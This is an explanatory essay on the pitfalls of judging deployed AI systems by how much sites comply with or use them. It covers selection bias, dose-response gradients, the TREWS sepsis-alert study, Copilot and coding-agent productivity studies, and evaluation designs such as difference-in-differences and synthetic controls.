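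People use AI more when they are struggling. *The efficiency-gain illusion* (2026) let participants choose whether to use AI on each of four tasks, some easy and some difficult. Among those who used it for only some tasks, more people saved it for the difficult ones than for the easy ones. Comparing the finished tasks would then mean comparing difficult tasks done with AI to easy tasks done without it. In *Adoption of Generative Artificial Intelligence in the German Software Engineering Industry* (2026), a survey of 109 people, the heaviest users reported the largest productivity gains. The study suggests that they may have been weaker performers to begin with, but it also allows that they may have had tasks better suited to AI, become better at using it, or been enthusiasts who overestimated its benefits.

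Skilled people may override the system because they know something it doesn't. At the online fashion retailer Zalando, an algorithm sets prices by default, and managers who specialise in a type of clothing can replace them. Huelden, Jascisens and colleagues (2024), in *Human-Machine Interactions in Pricing*, report that managers overrode about 7% of daily prices, and that those prices accounted for about 15% of revenue and 7% of profit. The larger share of revenue could be because managers price well, or because they choose to work on products that sell a lot.

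Two experiments at Zalando better show what the overrides did. One blocked overrides that the company forecast would do badly, and profit rose. The other blocked all overrides, and revenue fell with no clear change in profit. In the second experiment, the overrides forecast to do well had increased profit. The same managers made both good and bad overrides, so a single compliance score per manager would have been a poor guide to who was helping.

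An evaluator can't assume which way the bias goes. Strong performers tend to be the most enthusiastic about a new, optional tool, as at the software company, so its effect is likely to be overstated. A tool that competes with people's expertise may instead put off the best performers, as the vending-machine company's recommender did at first.

### A gap that rises steadily with compliance

Defenders of the comparison often argue that the system works because sales rise step by step with compliance. The argument has a respectable history. In 1965 the epidemiologist Austin Bradford Hill listed a dose-response curve among the things to look for when deciding whether a link is causal. His example was the steady rise in lung cancer deaths with the number of cigarettes smoked a day.

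Heilman and colleagues make a version of this argument about Copilot. They compared different weeks of the same engineer's work and found that engineers completed 21% more pull requests (proposed changes to shared code) in weeks of low use than in weeks without Copilot, 39% more in weeks of moderate use and 41% more in weeks of high use. They take the levelling off as further support, because they would expect a real benefit to have diminishing returns.

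But a confounder can produce both patterns. The next table groups the 40 stores by how thorough their managers are, with eight stores at each of five levels. More thorough managers follow more of the advice and also run better stores. The advice is worthless, so sales would be the same without the system. The last two columns show two ways thoroughness might affect sales.

| Manager's thoroughness | Share of advice followed | Sales if each level adds the same | Sales if each level adds less |
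|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 100 | 100 |
| 2 | 35% | 103 | 105 |
| 3 | 50% | 106 | 109 |
| 4 | 65% | 109 | 111 |
| 5 | 80% | 112 | 112 |

Sales rise with compliance at every step in both columns, but the last rise is smaller. Good management would have diminishing returns just as good advice would, because a second shelf check helps less than the first.

If tuberculosis becomes steadily more common as people drink more alcohol, the cause may be overcrowding that increases with the drinking (*Assessing causality in epidemiology*). Outcomes can vary with adherence even when there is no active treatment. In *Why is greater medication adherence associated with better outcomes*, people who took a placebo less faithfully had more heart attacks and strokes.

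A gradient, in which outcomes improve steadily as compliance rises, is evidence that the system has an effect only to the extent that the gradient would be less likely if the system had none. It does count against a confounder that is either present or absent. For example, if someone argued that franchises both comply less and sell less, a steady rise among the franchises alone would need another explanation. But compliance varies by degree, and so do most of the things that drive it, such as skill, motivation and spare time, so they would be expected to produce a smooth rise even if the system had no effect.

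A system can be useful even if sites that use it more do no better than sites that use it less. *The Bradford Hill considerations on causality* notes that studies of asthma patients have found no dose-response relationship between inhaled steroids and lung function. If a recommender's main benefit is preventing one disastrous order a month, it could help every store that follows that one recommendation, whatever else the store ignores.

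At the software company, He and colleagues found that the heaviest quarter of AI users roughly tripled their output by the ninth month after adoption, while average users gained between 5% and 26% and light users gained nothing. They call the pattern descriptive because they sorted developers by how much they used AI *after* adopting it. Murphy-Hill and colleagues also interpret their own usage gradient as an association, since the weeks of heaviest use may have been weeks with easier work.

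### What adjustment can remove

The usual response to selection bias is to adjust for site characteristics, most simply by comparing similar sites. Suppose store size explains part of the 12 in the original example, because large stores sell more and most H stores are large.

| | H stores | L stores | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large stores | 120 (15 stores) | 113 (5 stores) | 7 |
| Small stores | 104 (5 stores) | 97 (15 stores) | 7 |
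| All stores | 116 | 101 | 15 |

Among stores of the same size, the gap is 7 instead of 15. Adjusting for size removes 8 of the 12 that was bias. The remaining 7 consists of the real difference of 3 in effects received and 4 from something else, such as better managers. The evaluator sees only the 7 and cannot tell how much of it is bias, so the drop from 15 to 7 doesn't show that the problem is nearly solved.

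Manager quality is particularly hard to adjust for. Metcalfe and colleagues found it generally hard to explain with their data from the two retail chains, so adjusting for floor space, region and staff numbers will leave much of its effect in place.

Some adjustments make the estimate worse, because recommenders often work by changing one of the things the company records and might adjust for. If the 40 stores' recommender raises sales by preventing empty shelves, comparing only stores with equally full shelves hides that benefit. Heilman and colleagues knowingly accept a similar limitation. They hold engineers' coding time constant because busy weeks increase both Copilot use and output. But Copilot may also save coding time, and their estimate leaves that benefit out. They describe the result as output per unit of effort, which clearly answers a narrower question. Characteristics that a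 site had before the system arrived are safer to adjust for, because the system can't have changed them.

Adjusting for a variable that affects sales only through compliance can increase the bias. Suppose a chain gave a clearer screen to a random half of its stores, which raised their compliance by 30 percentage points, and that keen managers complied 30 points more than others. From a base of 20%, a keen manager with the clearer screen reaches 80%. Even without the system, stores with keen managers would have sold 12 more units than the others. Comparing stores at 80% with stores at 20% therefore gives a bias of 12 units over 60 points of compliance. If we adjust for the screen by comparing only stores that have the same one, keen and other managers differ by 30 points but the bias is still 12 units, so the bias per point of compliance doubles. The adjustment removes the only variation in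 compliance that was unrelated to store quality.

Comparing each site with itself at different times removes every lasting difference between sites, measured or not, so Heilman and colleagues compare an engineer's weeks with the same engineer's other weeks. This comparison doesn't remove influences that change from week to week and affect both use and output. They tested for such influences in several ways. An engineer's Copilot use predicted a difference of only 1–2% in teammates' output, so a deadline that put the whole team under pressure is an unlikely explanation. Using Copilot in programs such as Word and Excel, which should not help anyone write code, was associated with almost no change in the number of pull requests. Heilman and colleagues acknowledge that easier tasks or a burst of motivation could still explain some of the association.

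The chain could run a similar test with newspapers, if the recommender doesn't order them. If the H stores also sell more newspapers than L stores of the same size, the two groups differ in something other than the advice. If they don't, the comparison is somewhat more believable, but a manager can manage fresh food very well and pay no attention to newspapers.

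## Deployed systems judged by how much they were used

Published evaluations rarely use a comparison as simple as subtracting the L stores' sales from the H stores'. Researchers adjust for differences between the groups, or compare changes over time instead of levels. But if the groups still depend on how people responded to the system, some of the problem remains. How much depends on the design, as evaluations of a hospital alert, an office assistant and a customer-support assistant show.

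### A sepsis alert and the clinicians who confirmed it

Sepsis is an extreme response to infection that damages the body's organs, and patients are more likely to die the longer they wait for antibiotics. The Targeted Real-time Early Warning System (TREWS), developed at Johns Hopkins University, monitors patients' electronic records and alerts staff when a patient may have sepsis. Adams, Henry and colleagues (*Nature Medicine*, 2022) studied its use at five hospitals, where it monitored about 590,000 patients. Their analysis covers 6,877 patients who had sepsis and whose alert came before they received antibiotics. It groups them by whether a clinician confirmed the alert within three hours.

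| | Confirmed within 3 hours | Not confirmed within 3 hours |
|---|---|---|
| Patients | 4,220 | 2,657 |
| Blood lactate above 2 at the alert | 75% | 61% |
| Died in hospital | 14.6% | 19.2% |

The raw gap in mortality is 4.6 percentage points. Adams and colleagues adjusted for the patients' symptoms and severity of illness, which reduced the gap to 3.3 points (95% confidence interval 1.7 to 5.1), a relative difference of 18.7%. The patients with promptly confirmed alerts also had less organ failure and shorter stays.

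TREWS sent an alert for every patient in the table, so neither column shows what happens without it. The columns differ in what clinicians did next. To confirm an alert, a clinician enters a suspected infection in the system. The right-hand column contains alerts that clinicians never opened, opened and dismissed, or confirmed too late to count. *Human–machine teaming is key to AI adoption* (Henry, Kornfield and colleagues, 2022) reports that staff evaluated 73% of all TREWS alerts within three hours and 89% eventually, but confirmed only 38% of those they evaluated. Most of the rest were probably false alarms. But the 6,877 patients in the table all had sepsis, so a clinician who dismissed one of their alerts had considered sepsis and wrongly ruled it out.

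Ignored and dismissed alerts would bias the comparison for different reasons. An alert may go unopened because the ward is overstretched, in which case blood tests and antibiotics would be late too. A dismissed alert suggests that the patient's sepsis was hard to recognise, and such patients may do worse regardless of the software. Adams and colleagues did not adjust for clinicians' traits, so if those who answer alerts promptly are also better at treating sepsis, the alert's estimated effect includes the effect of their better care.

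The difference in lactate could bias the comparison in either direction. Lactate tends to rise in severe illness, so on this measure the promptly confirmed patients were sicker, which would make TREWS look worse. But high lactate also makes sepsis easier to spot. Since the adjustment narrowed the mortality gap, the unconfirmed patients were probably at higher risk on the other recorded characteristics taken together.

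An unrecorded difference between the groups could account for the gap that remains after adjustment. Suppose confirming an alert has no effect, and patients with puzzling symptoms die 11 points more often than patients who look the same in the records. If puzzling patients made up half of the unconfirmed group and a fifth of the confirmed group, the adjusted gap would be (0.5 − 0.2) × 11 = 3.3 points.

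The comparison may also understate the effect, because an alert that gets a doctor to the bedside sooner could help a patient even if nobody ever confirms it. Henry and colleagues interviewed 20 clinicians at one of the hospitals, and emergency staff said that TREWS helped them decide which patients to see first. Clinicians also commonly said that they relied on their own judgement when they disagreed with the system.

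The bias is probably still upward overall, because missing sepsis and being short of staff both raise mortality directly, but nobody knows how large the bias is.

Even if the 3.3-point estimate were unbiased, it would not be the effect of deployment. At the hospital where Henry and colleagues did their interviews, TREWS sent an alert only after a sign of organ damage, so some clinicians may already have suspected sepsis when they confirmed the alert. Leaving out patients already on antibiotics removes only the cases where somebody had acted on that suspicion. Clinicians promptly confirmed 61 of every 100 alerts. If they would have recognised 50 of those cases just as quickly without TREWS, the alerts made a difference for 11 patients in 100. If each of those patients gained the full 3.3 points, deployment would cut mortality among all patients with sepsis by about 0.4 points. The analysis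 also leaves out everyone who got a false alarm, some of whom may have received unnecessary antibiotics.

Adams and colleagues described their result as an association and concluded that early warning systems have the potential to improve outcomes. They defended the design by arguing that randomising such an alert is hard and that studies comparing a hospital before and after it arrives have biases of their own. Both points are fair. A doctor who gets alerts about half the patients on a ward may become more watchful with the other half. Before-and-after comparisons also pick up other changes, and the hospital in the interview study switched off an older, rule-based sepsis alert when TREWS arrived. But the flaws of a before-and-after study don't make the confirmed and unconfirmed patients alike.

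### How reviews retell the sepsis result

People who cite the study tend to leave out this caution. In *Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence in Intensive Care Medicine*, Hadweh, Niset and colleagues (2025) write that Adams and colleagues "demonstrated" that mortality fell by 3.3 points when clinicians acted on alerts within three hours, compared with unaddressed alerts. The comparison group also contained alerts that clinicians had addressed and dismissed. Hadweh and colleagues call the study rare prospective evidence that an AI alert can affect patients' outcomes. A prospective study is planned before the outcomes occur. This guards against some problems, such as choosing the question after seeing the answer, but it does not affect which alerts clinicians confirm.

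A later passage of the same review links TREWS to a 20% relative reduction in sepsis mortality in a study of more than 500,000 patient encounters. This seems to be the 18.7% figure, rounded up and reported without its comparison group. A reader could easily conclude that sepsis deaths at the hospitals fell by a fifth, but the figure is a difference between two groups of patients who all had the system.

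Hadweh and colleagues are more careful about the "AI Clinician", a system that suggests doses of fluids and of drugs that raise blood pressure for patients with sepsis. An analysis of old records suggested that mortality was lower when doctors' decisions had matched the system's suggestions, but they say the finding still needs testing in a prospective trial that intervenes in patients' care. As with TREWS, the comparison sorts patients by whether a doctor agreed with an algorithm. Here the doctors had not seen the suggestions, so the advice cannot have caused the agreement.

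Azamfirei, Cehan and colleagues (2026), in *Systems Bioengineering of Septic Shock Metabolism*, report the same 3.3-point difference in mortality as an association. They add that confounding may remain because nobody randomised the clinicians' responses, and that the design cannot establish that the alert caused the difference. Yet in one place they credit the better outcomes to timely "evaluation" of the alert. Dismissing an alert is also an evaluation, but the study counted dismissals in the comparison group.

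### Office workers with more than 100 uses

In August 2026 Microsoft Research published a study of activity logs from Microsoft 365, the software suite that includes Word, Outlook and Teams. It concentrated on heavy users, who used AI more than 100 times in 20 weeks, an average of more than once per working day. The study used difference-in-differences, which compares the change in one group with the change in another. According to Collab365 Spaces' summary, *Study of millions of Copilot Chat sessions*, AI adoption was associated with a 21.2% rise in heavy users' actions in productivity applications and a 7.1% rise in their communication actions. The summary describes both figures as associations for heavy users, not gains that every licence holder can expect.

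One improvement over the sepsis comparison is that this study counts only changes, so someone who has always written a lot of documents does not inflate the estimate. But the study picked its heavy users by what they did after they started using AI, and a person's workload can affect both how much they use AI and how many actions they take.

Suppose 100 office workers each perform 100 actions a week, then get an AI assistant that has no effect on how much they do. By chance, half move to busier projects and perform 130 actions a week, while the other half move to quieter ones and perform 70. Everyone uses the assistant once per 20 actions, so over 20 weeks the busy workers use it 130 times and the quiet ones 70 times. Only the busy workers pass the threshold of 100 uses, and their activity has risen by 30%. Similar workers without the assistant still average 100 actions a week, so difference-in-differences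 gives an effect of 30% when the true effect is zero.

Checking the weeks before adoption would not reveal the problem, because the two halves had identical histories. He and colleagues, whose usage groups also depend on behaviour after adoption, made this check at their software company. Before adoption, average and light users were much like the developers who never adopted AI. Heavy users' output swung widely, but it was not climbing as adoption approached. This check can detect people who were already becoming more productive, but not a project that starts after adoption.

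Microsoft's study of command-line coding tools avoided part of the problem by deciding early who counted as an adopter. Murphy-Hill and colleagues counted active engineers as adopters if they used either tool at all between 5 and 11 January 2026, whether or not they kept using it. An engineer whose busy project ended in February therefore stayed in the group. Murphy-Hill and colleagues point out that the estimate would still be wrong if adopters happened to be working on a product that shipped soon afterwards.

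In the same study, engineers merged 15.0% more pull requests when they used the tools three days a week and 50.1% more when they used them five or more days. If the benefit rose in proportion to use, a 15% gain at three days would become 25% at five. Increasing returns could explain the larger gain, but so could engineers using the tools more in busy weeks, as in the Copilot study.

A second difficulty with the Microsoft 365 study is that it counts actions in applications rather than finished pieces of work. A worker who asks AI for a draft and then makes 30 small corrections may record more actions than one who writes the document in a single sitting, even if the two documents are equally good and took equally long. Collab365 Spaces makes a related point about judging AI by the number of chat sessions, which does not measure whether drafts got better or needed less review.

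It isn't clear whether a rise or a fall in communication is good. *From Model Design to Organizational Design* (2025) cites a large study in which regular users of an AI assistant spent 31% less time on email each week, and treats this as a benefit. In the Microsoft 365 study, heavy users' communication actions rose by 7.1%. If those actions include sending more messages, colleagues have more to read, and a comparison of individuals would not count that reading time against the system.

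*Shifting Work Patterns with Generative AI* (2025), an earlier Microsoft experiment, measured something closer to output. Companies agreed to assign at least 50 of their Microsoft 365 Copilot licences to workers at random. Access produced only small, statistically insignificant increases in time spent in Word and in the number of documents people wrote. These averages included everyone with a licence, even the 10% who never opened the tool. The tool was also an early version, so the difference from the newer study's 21.2% doesn't measure that study's bias. It does suggest that the result for heavy users can be far from the average for everyone with a licence.

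Collab365 Spaces advises companies to choose one routine task and track only the heavy users for a few weeks before arguing for renewal or a wider rollout. This would leave out everyone else whose licence is up for renewal.

### A staggered rollout and a split by compliance

Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond (2025), in *Generative AI at Work*, report both kinds of evidence about the same system. They studied a Fortune 500 company whose customer-support agents answer questions by text chat. An AI assistant suggests replies during the conversation, which the agent can send, edit or ignore. The company introduced the assistant gradually, so some agents had it before others. *Uneven Self-Reported AI Use* (2026) describes the study as a staggered field deployment involving 5,172 agents.

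Access to the assistant raised the number of issues an agent resolved per hour by 15% on average. An earlier version of the study put the gain at 14%, the figure cited in *Early Impacts of M365 Copilot* (2025). The study compares changes among agents who had received access with changes among those who had not, adjusting for lasting differences between agents, calendar month and time in the job. It counts every agent with access, so it estimates the effect of deployment. The company did not randomize the order of access, so the estimate assumes that the two groups would otherwise have changed in the same way.

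Brynjolfsson and colleagues also sorted the agents by the share of suggestions they followed, which averaged about 38%. The fifth of agents who followed the smallest share in their first month with the assistant gained about 10%, and the fifth who followed the largest share gained about 25%.

These may not be the effects of low and high compliance. An agent without the assistant has no compliance score, so the researchers could compare the most compliant agents only with agents who were waiting for access, some of whom would turn out to be compliant and some of whom would not.

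In the 40-store example, suppose the chain gives the recommender to ten H stores and ten L stores and makes the other 20, also half of each kind, wait. The waiting stores' average sales rise from 105 to 106, because half of them grow by 2 and the other half don't grow.

| Stores with the system | Before | After | Change | Change minus the waiting stores' 1 | True effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
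| 10 H stores | 110 | 116 | 6 | 5 | 4 |
| 10 L stores | 100 | 101 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| All 20 | 105 | 108.5 | 3.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 |

The estimate for all 20 stores is exactly right, but the estimate for the H stores is too high and the one for the L stores is too low by the same amount. The analysis counts the H stores' own growth as an effect of the system, while the L stores' lack of growth hides the system's effect there. A head office looking at the last rows of such an analysis would conclude that the system does nothing in L stores, when it actually brings in $1,000 a week in each.

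Customer-support agents who follow more suggestions might likewise be the ones who would have improved fastest anyway, perhaps because they take advice of all kinds. They might also have had more to gain. The assistant helped less experienced and less skilled agents the most, while the most experienced and skilled agents became slightly faster but their quality slipped a little. If novices also follow more suggestions, part of the difference between 10% and 25% is due to inexperience. The 25% could still accurately describe what those agents gained, but it would be a poor forecast of what a veteran would gain by following more suggestions.

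The split by skill and experience is more reliable than the split by compliance. The company's records show how skilled each agent was before the assistant arrived, including agents still waiting for access, so Brynjolfsson and colleagues could compare novices who had the assistant with novices who did not yet have it. Compliance can be measured only after an agent gets access.

The 10% gain among the least compliant agents is the most informative number in the split. If the benefit came entirely from following suggestions and rose in proportion to how many were followed, these agents should have gained much less than the average of 15%. Perhaps the suggestions help people who read them and then write their own replies, as an alert can help a patient whose doctor never confirms it. Or the rollout may have included something besides the suggestions, such as training or extra attention from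 managers. The split isn't enough to tell which explanation is right.

The agents who followed the most suggestions gained the most, which is some evidence that the suggestions themselves matter. If training alone had produced the gain, there would be less reason to expect this pattern, though keen agents might also learn more from training. The pattern doesn't support setting agents a target for following suggestions. An agent who accepts 38% of them is presumably choosing the useful ones, and the other 62% could be worth much less or could slow the conversation down.

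## Baselines from before deployment

A chain that has sorted its stores by compliance can test the comparison with records it already holds. It compares the same two groups' sales in a period before the recommender existed. This is a placebo check. The system cannot have affected sales before it was deployed, so any gap in that period must have another cause. The H stores sold 110 a week then and the L stores sold 100, so a gap of 10 already existed, out of the 15 that the evaluator was about to credit to the AI.

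The check takes an afternoon, and a compliance-stratified comparison published without it deserves suspicion. But it finds only differences that existed before deployment, so it misses the 2 that came from the H stores' own growth.

### Before and after in every store

The simplest estimate that uses a baseline compares average sales before and after deployment and ignores compliance. The average across the 40 stores rose from 105 to 108.5, so this estimate is 3.5, but the true effect of deployment is 2.5. The extra 1 is growth that would have happened without the system. If sales would instead have fallen by 3, the same system would have left them at 104.5, and the evaluator would conclude that it had done slight harm.

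A longer baseline helps because the evaluator can project the old trend forward and compare actual sales with the projection. This design is called an interrupted time series. If average sales in the four quarters before deployment were 102, 103, 104 and 105, the projection is 106 and the estimated effect is 2.5, which is correct.

The projection can change the estimated effect a lot. *Reduction in hospital-wide mortality after implementation of a rapid response team* covers about 156,000 patients at a hospital that set up a team to treat patients who deteriorate on the wards. Deaths fell from 15.50 to 13.74 per 1,000 discharges, a drop of 11%. Adjusting for the trend over the previous three years raised the estimated reduction to 17.5% and the estimated number of deaths avoided from 139 to 264, which implies that mortality had been rising. The adjustment also widened the 95% confidence interval,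 from 4% to 18% before to 2% to 31% after, because the evaluator has to estimate the trend too.

Seasonal variation can be mistaken for a change in trend. *Immediate reductions, uncertain durability* (Wang, 2026) tracked prescribing errors at a Chinese hospital for 46 months, during which the hospital reordered its prescribing software's menus to list the recommended way of giving each drug first. Errors in this choice immediately fell by 46%. Wang's estimates imply that these errors had been falling by about 2.6% a month before the change and rose by 2.5% a month after it. At those rates, they would return in about a year to the level projected from the earlier trend. But when Wang adjusted for the time of year, the change in trend was no longer statistically significant.

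A long baseline also cannot separate the recommender's effect from that of anything else that started in the same month. If the chain launched a loyalty card the week it switched on the system, the time series would show one jump with two possible causes.

### Subtracting another group's change

Difference-in-differences deals with shared influences by subtracting the change in a comparison group. Applied to the two compliance groups, it gives

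(116 − 110) − (101 − 100) = 6 − 1 = 5

The subtraction removes every lasting difference between the groups, including the 10 in the placebo check, and anything that raised all the stores' sales equally, such as a warm summer. What remains is

5 = (4 − 1) + (2 − 0)

where 3 is the difference between the effects the groups received and 2 is the difference in how much they would have grown anyway.

An evaluator who remembers that the L stores also have the system might divide the 5 by the compliance gap of 0.6 to estimate the effect of full compliance. The result is 8.3, but the true figure is 5. Head office would then expect forcing full compliance on the 20 L stores to bring in about $133,000 a week, when it would bring in $80,000.

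The calculation would have been right if the H stores had not been growing faster. The assumption that it needs is parallel trends, meaning that without the system both groups' average sales would have changed by the same amount:

average of Y(0) after − Y(0) before, in H stores = the same average in L stores

The groups may start at different levels, but they must follow the same trend. In the example, the left side is 2 and the right side is 0, but an evaluator at a real chain would not observe either value. Dividing by the compliance gap also requires that the same amount of compliance benefit both groups equally, as the earlier example with gains of 6 and 1 showed.

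A comparison group without the system avoids the division but doesn't guarantee parallel trends. Suppose the H stores ask for the recommender first and the L stores are still waiting. The estimate is (116 − 110) − (100 − 100) = 6, although the recommender's effect on the H stores is only 4. The waiting stores in the previous section worked as a comparison for the whole group because they had the same mix of H and L stores as the group that went first.

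Parallel trends can also hold in percentages and fail in dollars. If prices rise by 10% and nothing else changes, the H stores go from 110 to 121 and the L stores from 100 to 110. Both groups grow by 10%, but the H stores gain 1 more. An evaluator should pick the scale before looking at the results, ideally with a reason to think the groups move together on it.

### Trends before the system arrived

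An event study repeats the placebo check for every period on record. It tracks the gap between the groups before and after the system is deployed to see whether the gap was stable beforehand. Here are two possible histories for the 40 stores, both ending in the same sales figures.

| Gap between H and L stores | Three quarters before | Two quarters before | Last quarter before | After, with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
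| H stores have been growing for a while | 6 | 8 | 10 | 15 |
| H stores have only just started growing | 10 | 10 | 10 | 15 |

In the top row, the event study shows the gap widening by 2 a quarter before deployment. The evaluator can see that parallel trends fail and, if the drift would have continued, can subtract 2 from the 5 to get the correct 3. In the bottom row, the gap is flat before deployment, so the event study shows no problem, but the estimate of 5 is still wrong by 2. Perhaps a housing estate opened near the H stores in the same quarter as the system. A flat history makes parallel trends more believable, but the assumption is about how the gap would have changed afterwards without the system.

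Stores can also pass because the data are noisy. Suppose ordinary variation in sales gives the estimated drift a standard error of 1.5. Then a real drift of 2 a quarter would be statistically significant only about 27% of the time, and an evaluator who reads "not significant" as "no trend" would usually miss it. It is better to report the largest drift the data can't rule out, and to ask whether a drift that large would account for the result.

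### Sites that adopt after a bad spell

Sites often adopt a new tool because they have been doing badly. Suppose every store in a chain averages 100 in sales per quarter, and luck moves each store's sales up or down by 6 in any quarter. The chain gives a worthless recommender to the stores that sold 94 last quarter. Next quarter their luck is as likely to be good as bad, so their average sales return to 100 through regression to the mean, and the before-and-after estimate of the recommender's effect is 6.

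Difference-in-differences makes the error larger here. The comparison stores are the ones that had a good quarter, selling 106, and their sales also return to 100. The estimate is (100 − 94) − (100 − 106) = 12, twice the error of the simpler method.

An event study would show the adopters' sales falling just before adoption. Economists call this Ashenfelter's dip, after Orley Ashenfelter, who noticed in the 1970s that people's earnings tended to drop shortly before they joined job-training programmes. The usual remedy is to leave out the last few periods before adoption and use an earlier, longer baseline. That works in this example, because a year of earlier sales would average about 100. But if the bad quarter came from a new competitor next door, the store wouldn't have recovered by itself, and a baseline from before the competitor opened would make a useful system appear to have no effect.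 The evaluator has to find out why the sites adopted when they did, which sales records seldom show.

### Sites that start at different times

Large rollouts are usually staggered, like the one at the customer-support company. For years the standard way to analyse them was a regression with controls for each site and each period (a "two-way fixed effects" regression). This method can give badly wrong estimates when the system's effect grows over time.

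Suppose half the stores start using the system in January and half in April, and no store's sales would have changed without it. Each store gains 2 in its first quarter with the system and 6 in its second, once the manager has learned to use it.

| Change in sales since last year | October–December | January–March | April–June |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stores that start in January | 0 | 2 | 6 |
| Stores that start in April | 0 | 0 | 2 |

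Between the first two quarters, the January stores gain 2 and the waiting stores gain nothing, so the estimate is 2, which is correct. Between the last two quarters, the regression also uses the January stores as a comparison group for the April stores. The January stores gain 4 and the April stores gain 2, so this comparison gives −2. With these groups, the regression weights the two comparisons equally and its estimate is zero, even though every store is better off.

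At the software company with the AI mandate, He and colleagues found that developers' output of pull requests rose by about 12% when they started using AI and kept rising with accumulated use, to about 1.5 times its level before they used AI.

Newer estimators fix the problem by comparing sites that have the system only with sites that don't have it yet, so they can't estimate the effect in periods when every site has it. In the table, every store has the system by April, so the data give no clean estimate of the 6. A chain that wants to know the long-run effect needs to delay the system at some stores for longer.

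### Coding tools at 718 firms

Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, used a staggered difference-in-differences design on a much larger scale, comparing firms that adopted AI coding tools early with firms that adopted them late or not at all. Their data come from Jellyfish, a company that tracks the work of engineering teams, and cover about 300 million work events by 700,000 workers at 718 firms between January 2021 and March 2026.

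AI assistants, which suggest code as an engineer types or answer questions in a chat, raised lines of code by 12%, commits (saved changes to code) by 9% and pull requests by 5%, but only the result for commits was statistically significant. Semi-autonomous AI agents raised the three measures by 30%, 20% and 23%, all statistically significant. Yet neither tool clearly increased the number of issues or larger projects that firms completed. For agents, the data rule out a rise in completed work of more than 12%. Chen and Stratton attribute the lack of a clear increase to a bottleneck in review, because engineers spent longer reviewing code after agents were introduced and sent more of it back for revision.

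The firms chose when to adopt. Chen and Stratton argue that the timing depended largely on how long a firm took over legal approval, security checks and pilots, which plausibly has little to do with how fast the firm was growing. That is reasonable, but a firm may speed up legal approval because it expects a busy year or needs to cut costs. As with the H stores that asked for the system first, some of the adopters' growth could then be mistaken for an effect of AI.

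Their other results partly answer this worry. If adopters had simply been expanding, they should also have completed more projects and hired more people. But completed work barely changed, and total employment did not change detectably. The estimate for agents rules out a fall in total employment of more than 2.9%. A confounder would have to raise the amount of code without raising much else, which could happen if, for example, firms that buy agents also tell their engineers to submit work in smaller, more frequent pieces.

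Chen and Stratton compare firms, so their estimates include engineers who never opened the tool and are close to the effect of deployment. They give this as the likely reason why their estimates are at the low end of the literature. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* follows more than 100,000 individual GitHub developers in an event study that matches AI users with other developers. It finds that by the time developers use autonomous agents, commits have risen by a cumulative 180%, but the number of projects by only 50% and releases by 30%. Individual developers may get far more from agents than the average employee of a firm that buys them. They may also take up an agent in the week they start something ambitious.

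It can be hard to tell when a site adopted an AI system. In an earlier write-up, Chen and Stratton counted a firm as an adopter from the day it started using a business licence for GitHub Copilot or the AI code editor Cursor. If engineers were already using personal accounts, the baseline would include some of the AI's benefit, and the estimate would be too small. *AI IDEs or Autonomous Agents?* (2026), a study of software projects on GitHub, has a similar problem because its main dataset starts in December 2024, after most of the agents had come out. It therefore searches pull requests back to January 2024. It also separates projects that had used AI code editors before from those that showed no trace of them, since the first group's baseline already includes some AI use.

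A better design uses timing that the firms did not choose. *AI-Assisted Programming and Labor Demand* (2026) compares firms that went through a review earlier with firms that went through it later. A year after review, firms were 20 percentage points more likely to have adopted Copilot than firms still waiting. This design still needs parallel trends, but they are easier to believe between firms reviewed early and late than between eager and reluctant adopters.

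Chen and Stratton are still revising their paper. Woodruff (2026) reports in *Code Review Is the Bottleneck. That's the Good News* that a November version covers 655 firms through August 2026.

### Building a comparison site

Sometimes only one site gets the system, and no other site resembles it. Alberto Abadie and Javier Gardeazabal faced a version of this problem in 2003 when estimating the economic cost of terrorism in the Basque Country. They compared the region with a weighted average of other Spanish regions, now known as a synthetic control.

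Suppose one H store gets the recommender, and stores P and Q, which belong to a sister chain, do not.

| Weekly sales | Three quarters before | Two quarters before | Last quarter before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H store, gets the system | 106 | 108 | 110 | 116 |
| Store P | 112 | 116 | 120 | 124 |
| Store Q | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Half P, half Q | 106 | 108 | 110 | 112 |

The evaluator first looks for weights on the stores without the system that best reproduce the H store's sales before it arrived. The weights can't be negative and must add up to 1. Formally, they minimise

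Σ (H store's sales in quarter *t* − weighted average of the other stores' sales in quarter *t*)²

summed over the quarters before the system. Here half P and half Q fits perfectly. The evaluator then applies the same weights to the later sales, which gives 112, and subtracts that from the H store's 116. The estimate is 4, which is the true effect. Neither P nor Q alone would have given the right answer, and nor would a difference-in-differences comparison with either of them.

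To judge whether a gap of 4 is more than noise, the evaluator pretends that each of the other stores got the system, builds a synthetic control for it, and measures the gap. Two other stores are far too few. With 20 other stores, the real store's gap would be the largest of the 21 about 5% of the time by chance.

A perfect fit is stronger evidence when it covers many periods. With data from only three quarters and 50 stores to choose from, some weighted average of stores will match the past by chance. The method also fails for an unusual site. If the H store had sold 126, 128 and 130 before the system, no weighted average of P and Q could match it, because neither store ever sold that much.

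Synthetic difference-in-differences handles that case. It allows a constant gap between the site and its comparison, so the weights only need to reproduce changes in the site's sales. Half P and half Q still works, with a steady gap of 20. The method also weights the earlier periods, giving more weight to those when sales at the stores without the system were closest to their current level. Here the last quarter gets all the weight, since P's 120 is closest to its later 124. The method then runs an ordinary difference-in-differences using both sets of weights. If the store now sells 136, the estimate is (136 − 130) − (112 − 110) = 4.

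Like all of these designs, both methods assume that the relationship between the sites before the system was deployed would have continued without it. The medicine-allocation trial in Sierra Leone also drew on methods from this family, but it had random assignment too.

### Records that change when the alert arrives

A baseline is useful only if it measures the same thing as the later figures, and introducing an AI system can change what people record. Biesack (2026), in *Beyond the Alert*, points out that recorded sepsis hospitalisations in Massachusetts have more than tripled in a decade, and asks how much of the rise is due to illness and how much to documentation. This matters for studies of death rates because recording more mild cases can lower the rate. If a hospital records 100 sepsis cases and 20 of the patients die, mortality is 20%. If a new alert leads doctors to record 50 milder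 cases as well, and 2 of those patients die, mortality drops to 14.7% even though the alert saved nobody.

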